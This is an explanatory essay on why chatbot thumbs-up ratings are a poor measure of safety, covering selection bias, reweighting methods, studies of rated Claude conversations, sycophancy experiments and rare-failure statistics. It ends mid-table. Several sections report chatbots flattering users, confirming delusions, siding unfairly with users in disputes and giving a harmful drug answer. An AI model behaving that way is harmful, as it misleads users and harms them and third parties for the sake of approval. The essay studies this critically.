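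In May, the Facebook survey estimated the vaccination rate at 70%, 17 points above the official figure of 53% (Harvard Gazette, *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, 2021). The Census Bureau's survey was 14 points too high, and the small Axios–Ipsos panel was off by about four. The Facebook survey's margins of error were too small to see on a graph. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April its quarter of a million weekly responses were less informative than a random sample of ten people.

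Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, repeated the analysis in India, where the Facebook survey collected about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points. They estimated its effective sample size at two. A telephone survey that selected people at random was still off by 14 points, and its roughly 2,700 respondents gave an effective sample size of about nine. Random selection is evidently not enough if many of the people selected decline to answer.

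The response rate is a weak guide to the size of this error. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes how the survey researchers Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 studies and found very little correlation between the rate of nonresponse and the bias it caused. The covariance formula shows how this can happen. If satisfied users go from rating 2% of the time to 4%, and dissatisfied users from 1.2% to 2.4%, the covariance and the mean of p both double, so there are twice as many ratings but the approval share stays at 71.4%, with the same error.

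A low rating rate doesn't prove that an approval share is wrong. The National Research Council notes that the Pew Research Center compared a survey that had a 25% response rate with a more thorough one that reached 50%, and found no statistically significant difference in 77 of 84 comparisons. This is less reassuring for thumbs ratings than for most surveys, because people usually decide whether to take part in a survey before they have heard most of the questions, while a chatbot user decides whether to rate after reading the answer, and often because of it.

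Biased data may also measure changes better than levels. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook surveys had larger effective sample sizes for changes in vaccination over time than for vaccination rates themselves, and in the US data the same was true of differences between men and women. For thumbs, if the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' rating rates stays constant from one week to the next, the observed odds rise by the same factor as the true odds. An observed rise from 71% to 75% would then reflect a real improvement, from 60% to about 65% if the product was mediocre or from 85% to about 87% if it was good. But the US Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. There is no reason to expect a more stable bias in a chatbot preview that admits new users every week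 or moves its buttons.

### Weighting the ratings

Statisticians have worked on unrepresentative samples for a long time, and a company could reasonably hope to correct its ratings after collecting them.

Post-stratification is the simplest method. The analyst sorts all answers into groups, calculates the approval share among the rated answers in each group, and averages the shares according to how common each group is among all answers, rated or not. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are about code and half are about travel. Users are satisfied with 80% of the code answers and 50% of the travel answers, so the true approval share is 65%. They rate 3% of the code answers and 1% of the travel answers, whether they liked them or not. The raw approval share is 72.5%, because three quarters of the ratings are for code answers. Weighting the two topics equally brings the estimate down to the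 true 65%.

Suppose the answers are the same, but satisfaction now affects how often users rate: in both topics, satisfied users rate 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 1.2%. The approval share is then 87% for code, 62.5% for travel and 75.6% overall. Post-stratification lowers the overall figure to 74.7%. This removes less than one percentage point of an error of more than ten, because the remaining error is within each topic and reweighting changes only the mix of topics.

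Reweighting requires ratings to be missing at random, which means that among answers that look alike on everything the analyst has recorded, those with a rating must be as satisfying, on average, as those without. If the chance of a rating among such answers still depends on the user's opinion, the ratings are missing not at random. This is probably true of thumbs ratings, since pleasure and annoyance are among the main reasons people give them.

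Reweighting has corrected some surveys but not others. Women were more likely than men to answer a 2005 US survey on adult education, and weighting by sex solved the problem, according to the National Research Council. The usual weights cannot correct estimates of how many Americans do volunteer work, because volunteers are also more willing to answer surveys, even within demographic groups. Rating a product to help improve it is also a small act of volunteering. In the vaccine surveys, Facebook's weights left out education and race, and adding them would probably have helped. The Census Bureau weighted on both, but Bradley and colleagues found that its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May.

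The Literary Digest could have reweighted its 1936 poll, because its cards asked how people had voted in 1932. Of those who said they had voted that year, 50.7% said they had voted Republican, when the actual share was under 40%. Chance and colleagues correct for this by giving each former Republican a weight of about 0.78 and each former Democrat a weight of about 1.20. The reweighted poll correctly shows Roosevelt winning, but with only 276 electoral votes, when he actually won all but eight. Corrections of this kind lowered the average error per state from 18.6 points to 13 or 14. They fix the mix of former Republicans and Democrats. But if Democrats who had turned against Roosevelt were more likely to return their cards than those who still liked him, no weight based on the 1932 vote could correct for it.

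Inverse-probability weighting applies the same idea to individual ratings. The analyst estimates the chance that each answer would be rated and weights each rating by one divided by that chance, so a thumbs-up on an answer with a 1% chance of being rated stands for 100 answers. The estimate can draw on many characteristics at once, such as the topic, the device and how often the user has rated before, but not on satisfaction, which the company knows only for the answers that people rated. The method also needs every answer to have some chance of being rated. Tom, the invented user who never thinks about the buttons during his mental health crisis, has no chance of leaving a rating, and giving other people's ratings more weight can't make up for that. These weights work best when a researcher has set the chances in advance, as in a random sample.

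A company can record more than topics, such as whether the user rephrased the question, copied the answer or left. Reweighting thumbs ratings would work best if these signals captured nearly everything about satisfaction. Answers with the same signals would then differ little in how much people liked them, and missing at random would be a fair approximation. But the company could also estimate satisfaction directly from those signals, so it would have little need for the ratings.

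Of these methods, only selection models, which the economist James Heckman popularized in the 1970s, try to deal with ratings missing not at random. They describe a user's opinion and decision to rate with two linked equations and estimate how strongly the two depend on each other. That estimate is most reliable when something changes the chance of rating without changing anyone's opinion. A company could create this condition by showing a more prominent thumbs prompt to half its users, chosen at random. If the extra people who responded were less satisfied than those who rate without it, the users who stayed silent might be less satisfied too.

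Comparing the prompted half of users with the unprompted half would still give only a clue about the opinions of those who don't rate. The prompt adds two known numbers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts in the prompted half, but also two unknowns, the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond to it. To draw any conclusion about people who wouldn't rate with or without the prompt, the analyst has to assume a mathematical relationship between opinion and clicking, and extend it from the few per cent who rate to everyone else. The ratings can't confirm that this assumption is right.

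### A repair tested on simulated thumbs

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco Systems designed a correction specifically for chatbot thumbs ratings. They tested it on simulated ratings because real ones don't reveal the true satisfaction rate. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored chatbot answers from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user. They used software to sort the prompts by topic and discarded nearly half because they fitted no topic, which left 10,232 answers in 18 topics. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%.

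They then hid the scores and simulated which users would leave a rating. A satisfied user rated between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic. In the main test, a dissatisfied user was up to ten times as likely to rate as a satisfied one, again depending on the topic. The table gives the estimate from each method.

| Method | Estimate (truth: 62.5%) |
|---|---|
| Raw approval share | 26.2% |
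| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Bayesian model in which opinion has no effect on rating within a topic | 36.4% |
| Model with one satisfaction level and two rating rates, ignoring topics | 37.1% |
| Model in which opinion affects rating equally in every topic | 84.7% |
| Model in which the effect varies by topic, with weak assumptions about its size | 30.0% |
| The same model with informed assumptions about its size | 54.8% |

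The four Bayesian models with weak priors (vague starting assumptions) were off by 22 to 33 points, one of them in the opposite direction from the rest. The informed model was off by about 8 points, and its error stayed between 4 and 13 points when Morandi and Viswanathan varied the strength of the selection. In their abstract, they report that the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points over the same range, but in their detailed results the lower end is 2.5 points, in the setting where satisfaction had no effect on who rated.

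More elaborate modelling fails without outside information because there are more unknowns than observations. Within any topic, the company knows how many answers got a thumbs-up and how many got a thumbs-down. From those two counts, it would have to work out how many users were satisfied, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users do. For example, the mediocre product received 12,000 thumbs-up and 4,800 thumbs-down on a million answers. It would have received the same ratings if 85% of those answers had satisfied people, with satisfied users rating 1.41% of the time and dissatisfied users 3.2%. For any level of satisfaction between 1.2% and 99.5%, some pair of rating rates would produce these counts, so no algorithm can determine the true level from the counts alone.

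The informed model fills the gap with the assumptions that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with wide margins of error for both. It includes no informed assumption about how many users are satisfied. In 50 repetitions of the main test, its 95% interval contained the true value every time, while the simplest Bayesian model's much narrower interval never did.

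However, the test conditions favored the informed model. The 7% is the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew satisfied users' rating rates, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge calibrating it to the simulator. The simulated users also never pressed the wrong button. When satisfaction had no effect on whether users rated, the informed model was off by 12.5 points, five times the error of the raw average it was meant to correct.

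It also assumes that dissatisfied users click more. If a preview attracts enthusiasts, the correction makes matters worse. Applying the factor of 2.5 to the mediocre product, whose satisfied users were the keener raters, would move the estimate from 71% to 86%, when the truth is 60%. (The full model allows some uncertainty about the factor, so it might not go quite that far.)

For operators who want better numbers than these defaults, Morandi and Viswanathan recommend reading the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts off a dashboard and assuming, for this purpose only, that about half of all answers satisfy users. They argue that the guess does little harm. If thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by two to one, any true satisfaction rate between 30% and 70% implies that dissatisfied users are between 0.9 and 4.7 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and they consider their prior wide enough to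 cover that. They also say that the 30% to 70% range is wider than is reasonable for any commercial chatbot.

The paper's leading example is a deployed system with a raw approval share of 34% and a true quality of 83%. By the odds formula, its dissatisfied users would have been about 9.5 times as likely to rate, which is outside the prior's range and far above its centre of 2.5. The example is also weak evidence that real ratings are this misleading, because it comes from a 2025 technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. The paper describes the 83% as "recovered" quality, which suggests that the figure came from a correction and that nobody checked it independently.

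A company could check a correction against a small set of answers whose quality it already knows, as Morandi and Viswanathan advise. If it chose those answers at random and got a verdict on each from the user, it would have little need for the correction. In the main test, the informed model's interval ran from 38% to 72%, even with about 1,700 simulated ratings. A random sample of 30 answers would give an interval about as wide and require no assumption about who clicks.

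Even a perfect correction would recover only the share of answers that satisfied the people who received them. The covariance formula works for any Y, including whether a conversation was harmless, but a thumbs-up doesn't record harm, so reweighting thumbs can't estimate the share of conversations that were harmless. For example, a perfect correction would count Karl as satisfied because he got the abusive messages he asked for.

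## What a thumbs-up measures and which harms it misses

Karl's thumbs-up is an honest rating, but a rating records only one user's judgement at the moment they press the button. An answer can harm somebody other than the user, and the harm can come months later. The third premise, that an answer somebody approved did no harm, holds only if the user would notice every harm when rating. The invented conversations below cover the four combinations of who is harmed (the user or somebody else) and when (before or after the rating).

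| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs-up** | A shop manager asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up shifts running past midnight, and it works. | A woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks if she can also take the herbal remedy St John's wort. The chatbot wrongly says yes. She thanks it and takes both, and the remedy weakens the drug. |
| **Thumbs-down** | A man with a cold asks how many leftover antibiotics to take. The chatbot correctly says they don't work on colds and won't suggest a dose. | Ines corrects a wrong train date and the chatbot insults her. |

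An approval share depends only on this table's row totals, so it doesn't measure how many conversations were harmful. If 800 of 1,000 rated conversations got a thumbs-up and ten were harmful, the share is 80% whether all ten are in the top row or the bottom one. It would still be 80% if 300 were harmful. The 29% ceiling on harm in the Bing example depends on the third premise, and without that premise the approval share sets no ceiling.

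The man with the cold also matters because a company that treats every thumbs-down as a failure will count correct refusals against its product. Users can even mark a chatbot down for being honest about itself. In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants liked and trusted a chatbot less when it pointed out that it was an AI. Removing such statements might raise approval without making anyone safer.

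The case of the woman on warfarin disproves the premise as stated. Approved answers may still be harmful less often than disapproved ones, and this weaker premise might be useful.

### How a harmful answer earns approval

The simplest way a thumbs-up can miss a harm is that the user believes something false. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly equipped to judge the reply. Even a correct answer can mislead them. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out the rule behind some number sequences, which was that the numbers were even. Among those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it. Only 5.9% did among those who worked with an unmodified GPT chatbot, because it tended to supply examples that fitted what they already suspected. Each example could be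 correct, so a participant rating them one at a time would have had no reason to complain.

Other harms happen after the rating. The woman on warfarin rates the answer before she swallows anything, and ChatGPT's 2023 buttons wouldn't have let her change the rating later. Some harms build up too slowly for anyone to connect them with a particular answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a chatbot that supported users' views with one that stayed neutral, and reports that the supportive one made dealing with other people feel harder over time.

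A chatbot's answer can harm other people even when the user is less malicious than Karl. Someone might describe an argument with their partner and ask if the partner is manipulative. If the chatbot says yes, the user may feel relieved and give the answer a thumbs-up, even if it is unfair to the partner.

Users may also want help that endangers them. A person with an eating disorder who asks how to hide skipped meals from their family may be grateful for good tips. Some answers please users through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy makes the other problems worse, because a user who feels vindicated has little reason to check the answer.

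### Half a million rated Claude conversations

The largest test of the weaker premise uses ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They drew about 43,000 from each month except the last, which was incomplete. According to Anthropic, pressing either thumb shares the text of the conversation with the company. To protect privacy, AI models labelled the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

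The grades measured what Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment, which they divide into three kinds. A transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do, so they mostly graded the potential for each kind. They looked separately for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. The table gives their definitions and compares approval in each group with the average for all rated interactions.

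| Kind of distortion | What could happen | A severe case | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to hold false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot and adopts views that aren't their own | The user trusts only the chatbot on right and wrong | Above average | Well below average |
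| Action | The user hands over decisions that depend on their values | The user delegates many decisions across their life | Above average | Well below average |

The average approval share was 79.8%. Sharma and colleagues' text gives the direction of each difference but not its size, though no group could be more than about 20 points above the average. Even a small difference goes against the weaker premise. Suppose 5% of rated conversations had moderate or severe potential and 85% of those got a thumbs-up. Then 5.3% of approved conversations would have that potential, against 3.7% of disapproved ones, so a thumbs-up would make such potential slightly more likely.

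The last column matters more because it shows actual harm rather than the potential for it. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. In the paper's separate random sample of Claude conversations, one group of about 50 such users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies. Some ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, and most kept their beliefs. They are real examples of what happens to Tom, the invented user whose chatbot agrees that his family is plotting against him.

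The low approval in the other two rows is partly a result of the method. Users whose actions or moral judgements had been distorted tended to press thumbs-down, which looks more encouraging, but the labelling model often recognised these cases because the user expressed regret, so it selected people who were already unhappy. The analysis also covered the conversation only up to the rated message. If a user gave a thumbs-up to a draft, sent it to an ex-partner and regretted it the next day, the rating would count as ordinary approval. The value-judgement result may also rest on very few conversations, because the same search found no cases among the 1.5 million in the random sample.

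Sharma and colleagues had no data on how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer. People who bring their suspicions or love lives to a chatbot might rate it generously whatever it says. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user could approve of the last reply and dislike an earlier one that caused the high grade. The grades are approximate too. The larger model's grades were within one level of human labellers' grades more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale one level can separate "mild", which didn't count, from "moderate", which did.

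Timing could explain part of the above-average approval. Both the approval share and the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the study, so those conversations came disproportionately from months when approval was higher overall. Suppose that in the first half 73% of all ratings were positive and 2% of conversations had such potential, and that in the second half the figures were 84% and 6%. Even if users rated these conversations like any others within each half, their approval over the whole period would be 81%, against 78.5% overall. Sharma and colleagues found the higher approval in every topic they examined, but they don't describe a similar check by month. If timing did explain the entire difference, users would still have approved of these conversations as often as the rest, so the ratings would not have helped identify them.

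The study can't say how people like Karl rate, because the screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

### Approval and risk rising together

The share of rated Claude interactions with a thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also became more common among the rated ones, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though they stayed below 10%. Someone who tracked only the thumbs-up rate would have seen the product improving and missed this increase.

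The increase doesn't prove that Claude became more harmful. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Personal topics made up a growing share of the ratings, but the potential for harm also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

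Sharma and colleagues suggest another cause that could have raised both numbers. As models improve, fewer users have a reason to complain about basic failures like broken code. With fewer of these thumbs-down ratings, the approval share rises and personal conversations make up more of the rated interactions. Coding did shrink as a share of those interactions. If this is the main explanation, the rate of risky conversations among all users might not have changed.

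### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

An experiment can supply the comparison that Claude's ratings lack by randomly assigning similar people to different answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 Americans in total, on what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict.

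In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight rounds chatting about a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

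The table shows how much the flattering reply changed participants' answers, compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Answer | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source of reply varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
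| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality but were 10 to 28% less willing to make amends after reading them. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

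These are intentions measured minutes after the conversation, and nobody followed up to see who apologised. The live chats are the most realistic of the three experiments, but their results are the hardest to interpret as evidence of harm. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and no outside panel judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

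The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. Participants got either support or disapproval, so the difference in ratings could come from enjoying the support, resenting the disapproval, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a later study, offers a partial answer because it includes an ordinary chatbot. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of one OpenAI model. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary one had no special instructions. They first gave each version factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accurate version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

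Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions scored about the same as the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. But a company choosing between these chatbots by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one and had little reason to reject the one that nearly always gave in.

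This suggests that much of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was a penalty for disagreeing, with little extra reward for flattery. But the ordinary chatbot was already quite sycophantic, so the others may have had little approval left to gain.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and questions about plastic bans don't have a right answer, so their participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehood. The accurate version may also have come across as cold. They also didn't find that the sycophantic versions did any damage. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and in a second experiment, where 198 people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback, the final drafts were equally good. These results are evidence about approval more than harm. Cheng and colleagues have better evidence that an answer can please people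 while making them behave worse.

Warning users about flattery may not make them discount it. In the second of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants thought the reply came from an AI and half thought it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI rated it 0.64 points lower in quality, but the flattering replies swayed them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar effect when a label warned people about the chatbot. A company that added such a label and saw its ratings fall might wrongly conclude that users had become more careful.

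### What users notice, and when to take their word for it

Ratings do catch some harms. BlenderBot's users marked a few of its replies as rude, and the Claude users who regretted sending a message gave poor ratings. People can also recognise flattery, at least when it is heavy and someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots made to be sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference for a psychology study.

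People who notice flattery when asked about it directly may not notice it unprompted. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Users who do notice flattery may also complain somewhere other than the ratings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them, including worries that it validated harmful thoughts.

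Thumbs ratings should therefore catch a harm when it falls on the user and the user recognises it before rating. Insults and obvious mistakes often meet both conditions. A burst of thumbs-down is a good reason to read the conversations behind it, but a lack of them is poor evidence that there were no medical errors, delusions or harm to other people.

A deeper objection is that it's paternalistic to call an answer harmful when the adult who asked for it was pleased. Anthropic acknowledges that the users in its study asked "what should I do?" and usually accepted the reply, so they weren't passive victims. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as a harm in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and the high ratings might reflect what the researchers call "a robust human desire to defer". Some people in the online discussions also described benefits from a chatbot's validation, including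 better mental health.

One of Sharma and colleagues' own test cases supports the objection. At one in the afternoon, an exhausted user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five begs the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat something immediately, take ten minutes off and then work for 45. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user, asking what sounds more doable. The first reply is labelled as supporting disempowerment and the second as avoiding it. Plenty of sensible people would want the first reply, and a safety team that counted it as a harm would be overcounting harms.

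The objection is strongest in cases like this, where the user knows the facts, bears the consequences and disagrees with the researcher only about how to live. It is much weaker when approval depends on a false belief. The woman on warfarin wants her medicine to work, so calling the chatbot's answer harmful is consistent with her own goals. The objection fails for Karl because he can't consent on his colleague's behalf.

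Tom's case is harder because he would reject any suggestion that the chatbot is harming him, and a stranger reading the transcript can't be certain that his family means well. But he is in a crisis that affects his judgement, and the chatbot has been confirming a plot for three hours with no evidence except his own account. His thumbs-up, if he gave one, doesn't settle whether the conversation was harmful, and counting it as harmful doesn't override any choice of his.

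## Rare severe failures behind a high average

If Tom and everyone else the chatbot harmed had recognised the harm and pressed thumbs-down, and if the people who left ratings were representative of all users, the first three premises of the argument from approval to safety would hold. The fourth premise, that a high approval share means severe harm is rare enough, would still need support.

If one in 1,000 conversations with a chatbot that has 71% approval became severely harmful, approval would fall only to 70.9%, even if every harmed user switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down. The mediocre product in the earlier example collected 16,800 ratings. In a random sample of that size, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.35 points, more than three times the drop. For a 0.1-point fall between two weeks to reach two standard errors, the company would need about 1.6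 million ratings in each week. If one conversation in 10,000 were severely harmful, the fall would be 0.01 points and the company would need about 165 million ratings in each week.

Approval can also rise while severe failures become more common. If an update improves the travel answers enough to please another 2% of users, but severe failures increase from one to three in 1,000, approval rises from 71% to about 72.8%.

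The individual ratings would still be useful under these generous assumptions. About 4,900 of the 16,800 ratings would be thumbs-down, and about 17 of those would come from severely harmed users. Someone who read all 4,900 conversations could find the 17.

### What a clean record can rule out

A more direct approach is to draw conversations at random and check each one for severe harm. Even if the checkers find none, the true rate could be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no severe harm in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if none of the n conversations contains severe harm, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

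James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero. The table applies the rule to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

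| Conversations checked, all harmless | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Severe failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

A clean result from 30,000 conversations rules out severe failure rates above 1 in 10,000 only if the checkers recognise every severe failure. If they recognise only half, it rules out rates above 1 in 5,000. The conversations also have to be independent, and they may not be if the same people keep coming back. If all 30,000 come from 300 preview users, and the chatbot is dangerous to only one user in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 is such a person. The clean record is then much weaker evidence about the public than the number of conversations suggests.

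The limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's rate, so the new agent could be much worse or much better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that a doctor choosing between the agents should use neither zero nor 1.8%. They start from the belief that the new agent probably resembles the old one, update it with the results from the 167 patients, and get an average estimate of 0.022% with a 95% limit of 0.11%. When no failures have been seen yet, the estimate depends heavily on the starting belief. A chatbot company could base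 that belief on an earlier version of its product, but only if the new version behaves much like it.

### Lessons from drug trials

Drug regulators accept that the trials they require will miss rare reactions. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is a guideline for drugs that people take long term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Under it, companies usually test a drug on about 1,500 people in total and follow 100 of them for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, regulators consider a yearly rate above 3% reasonably unlikely, which is the rule of three again. They don't expect trials to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* adds that trials are too short and their patients too alike. A chatbot preview can easily have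 the same problems.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection in infants, is a well-documented case. According to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, trials of several candidate vaccines recorded five cases of intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 infants given a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the United States licensed RotaShield in August 1998. Voluntary reports from doctors and parents, medicine's nearest equivalent to a thumbs-down, then gave the first sign of a problem. Two large investigations estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

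Merck tested its own rotavirus vaccine in a four-year trial of about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) explain in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* that they expected only about eight cases of intussusception among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. An independent board could stop the trial if the vaccine group had significantly more cases than the placebo group. To pass, the vaccine also needed an upper 95% confidence limit of ten or less on its risk relative to placebo. With eight cases in total, that allowed at most four in the vaccine group. The vaccine passed, but once it and a similar one were in routine use, researchers in several countries found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*. The trials had been too small to detect a risk below 1 in 10,000.

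Chatbot companies have less excuse for small samples than vaccine researchers do. Adding an infant to a trial costs money and exposes a child to an unproven vaccine, while a chatbot preview produces conversations anyway. The hard part for the company is checking those conversations correctly. A sample of 30,000 would have been less than 0.1% of Bing's chats in the first month of its preview.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

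A company might try to forecast rare failures from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a chatbot can give only safe replies in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate each test prompt's chance of producing an unsafe reply, which can be anything from zero to one even though any single reply is either safe or unsafe. They then fit a line relating risk to the number of prompts, using the ten riskiest prompts, and extend it to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

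In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts based on 900 prompts predicted the worst result among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested for this task, the figure was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. This is impressive for a prediction about failures that haven't happened, but it's too rough to certify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones, and a conversation that goes wrong over three hours is hard to reduce to a single prompt.

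Realistic examples of a rare failure are also difficult to collect. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion short replies from a small language model and labelled them for simple behaviours, such as swearing. Across their 21 test tasks, the frequency of these behaviours ranged from about one reply in ten to one in 100,000. They then compared methods for producing more examples without waiting for them to occur by chance. Instructing the model to misbehave took little effort, but the results didn't match the replies it gave when it misbehaved unprompted. The methods that matched those replies most closely first had to find many genuine examples, which was the work they were supposed to avoid.

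### From conversations to users

Even a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations adds up for a regular user. A person who has three conversations a day would reach 1,000 in 11 months. If those conversations are independent, the chance of at least one severe failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

This calculation assumes that every conversation carries the same risk. If the risks differ but remain independent, a user's chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding failure in each of their conversations. The table shows two extreme cases for 1,000 users who have 1,000 conversations each. In both, 1 in 10,000 conversations is severely harmful, or about 100 of the million.

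| Who bears the risk | Risk per conversation | Users harmed at least once | Harmful conversations for each harmed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users equally | 1 in 10,000 | About 95 | About 1 |
| Ten vulnerable users | 1 in 100 for them, none for the others | 10 | About 10 |

A company that counted harmed users would report 9.5% in the first case and 1% in the second, but the second could easily be worse. Ten conversations that confirm one user's delusion may do far more damage than one harmful conversation with each of ten users, and users with delusions are already the least able to protect themselves.

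Long chats cause a similar problem, as they did at Bing. If they make up 1% of conversations and account for all the severe harm, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 means a rate of 1 in 100 for long chats. A random sample of 30,000 conversations contains only about 300 long chats. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or sex. If the company found no severe harm in the 300 long chats, the upper limit on their rate of severe harm would still be 1%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to check about 30,000 long chats, or about three million conversations if it kept sampling from all conversations at random.

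### Three rules for deciding

Even an exact rate of severe harm wouldn't settle whether it is rare enough, because that depends on how much harm a company should accept in return for the chatbot's benefits. For example, users might prefer a hypothetical chatbot called Heron to another called Wren, even though Wren causes severe harm less often. Wren also causes more minor harm, such as a wasted afternoon or bad shopping advice.

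| Per million conversations | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 850,000 | 800,000 |
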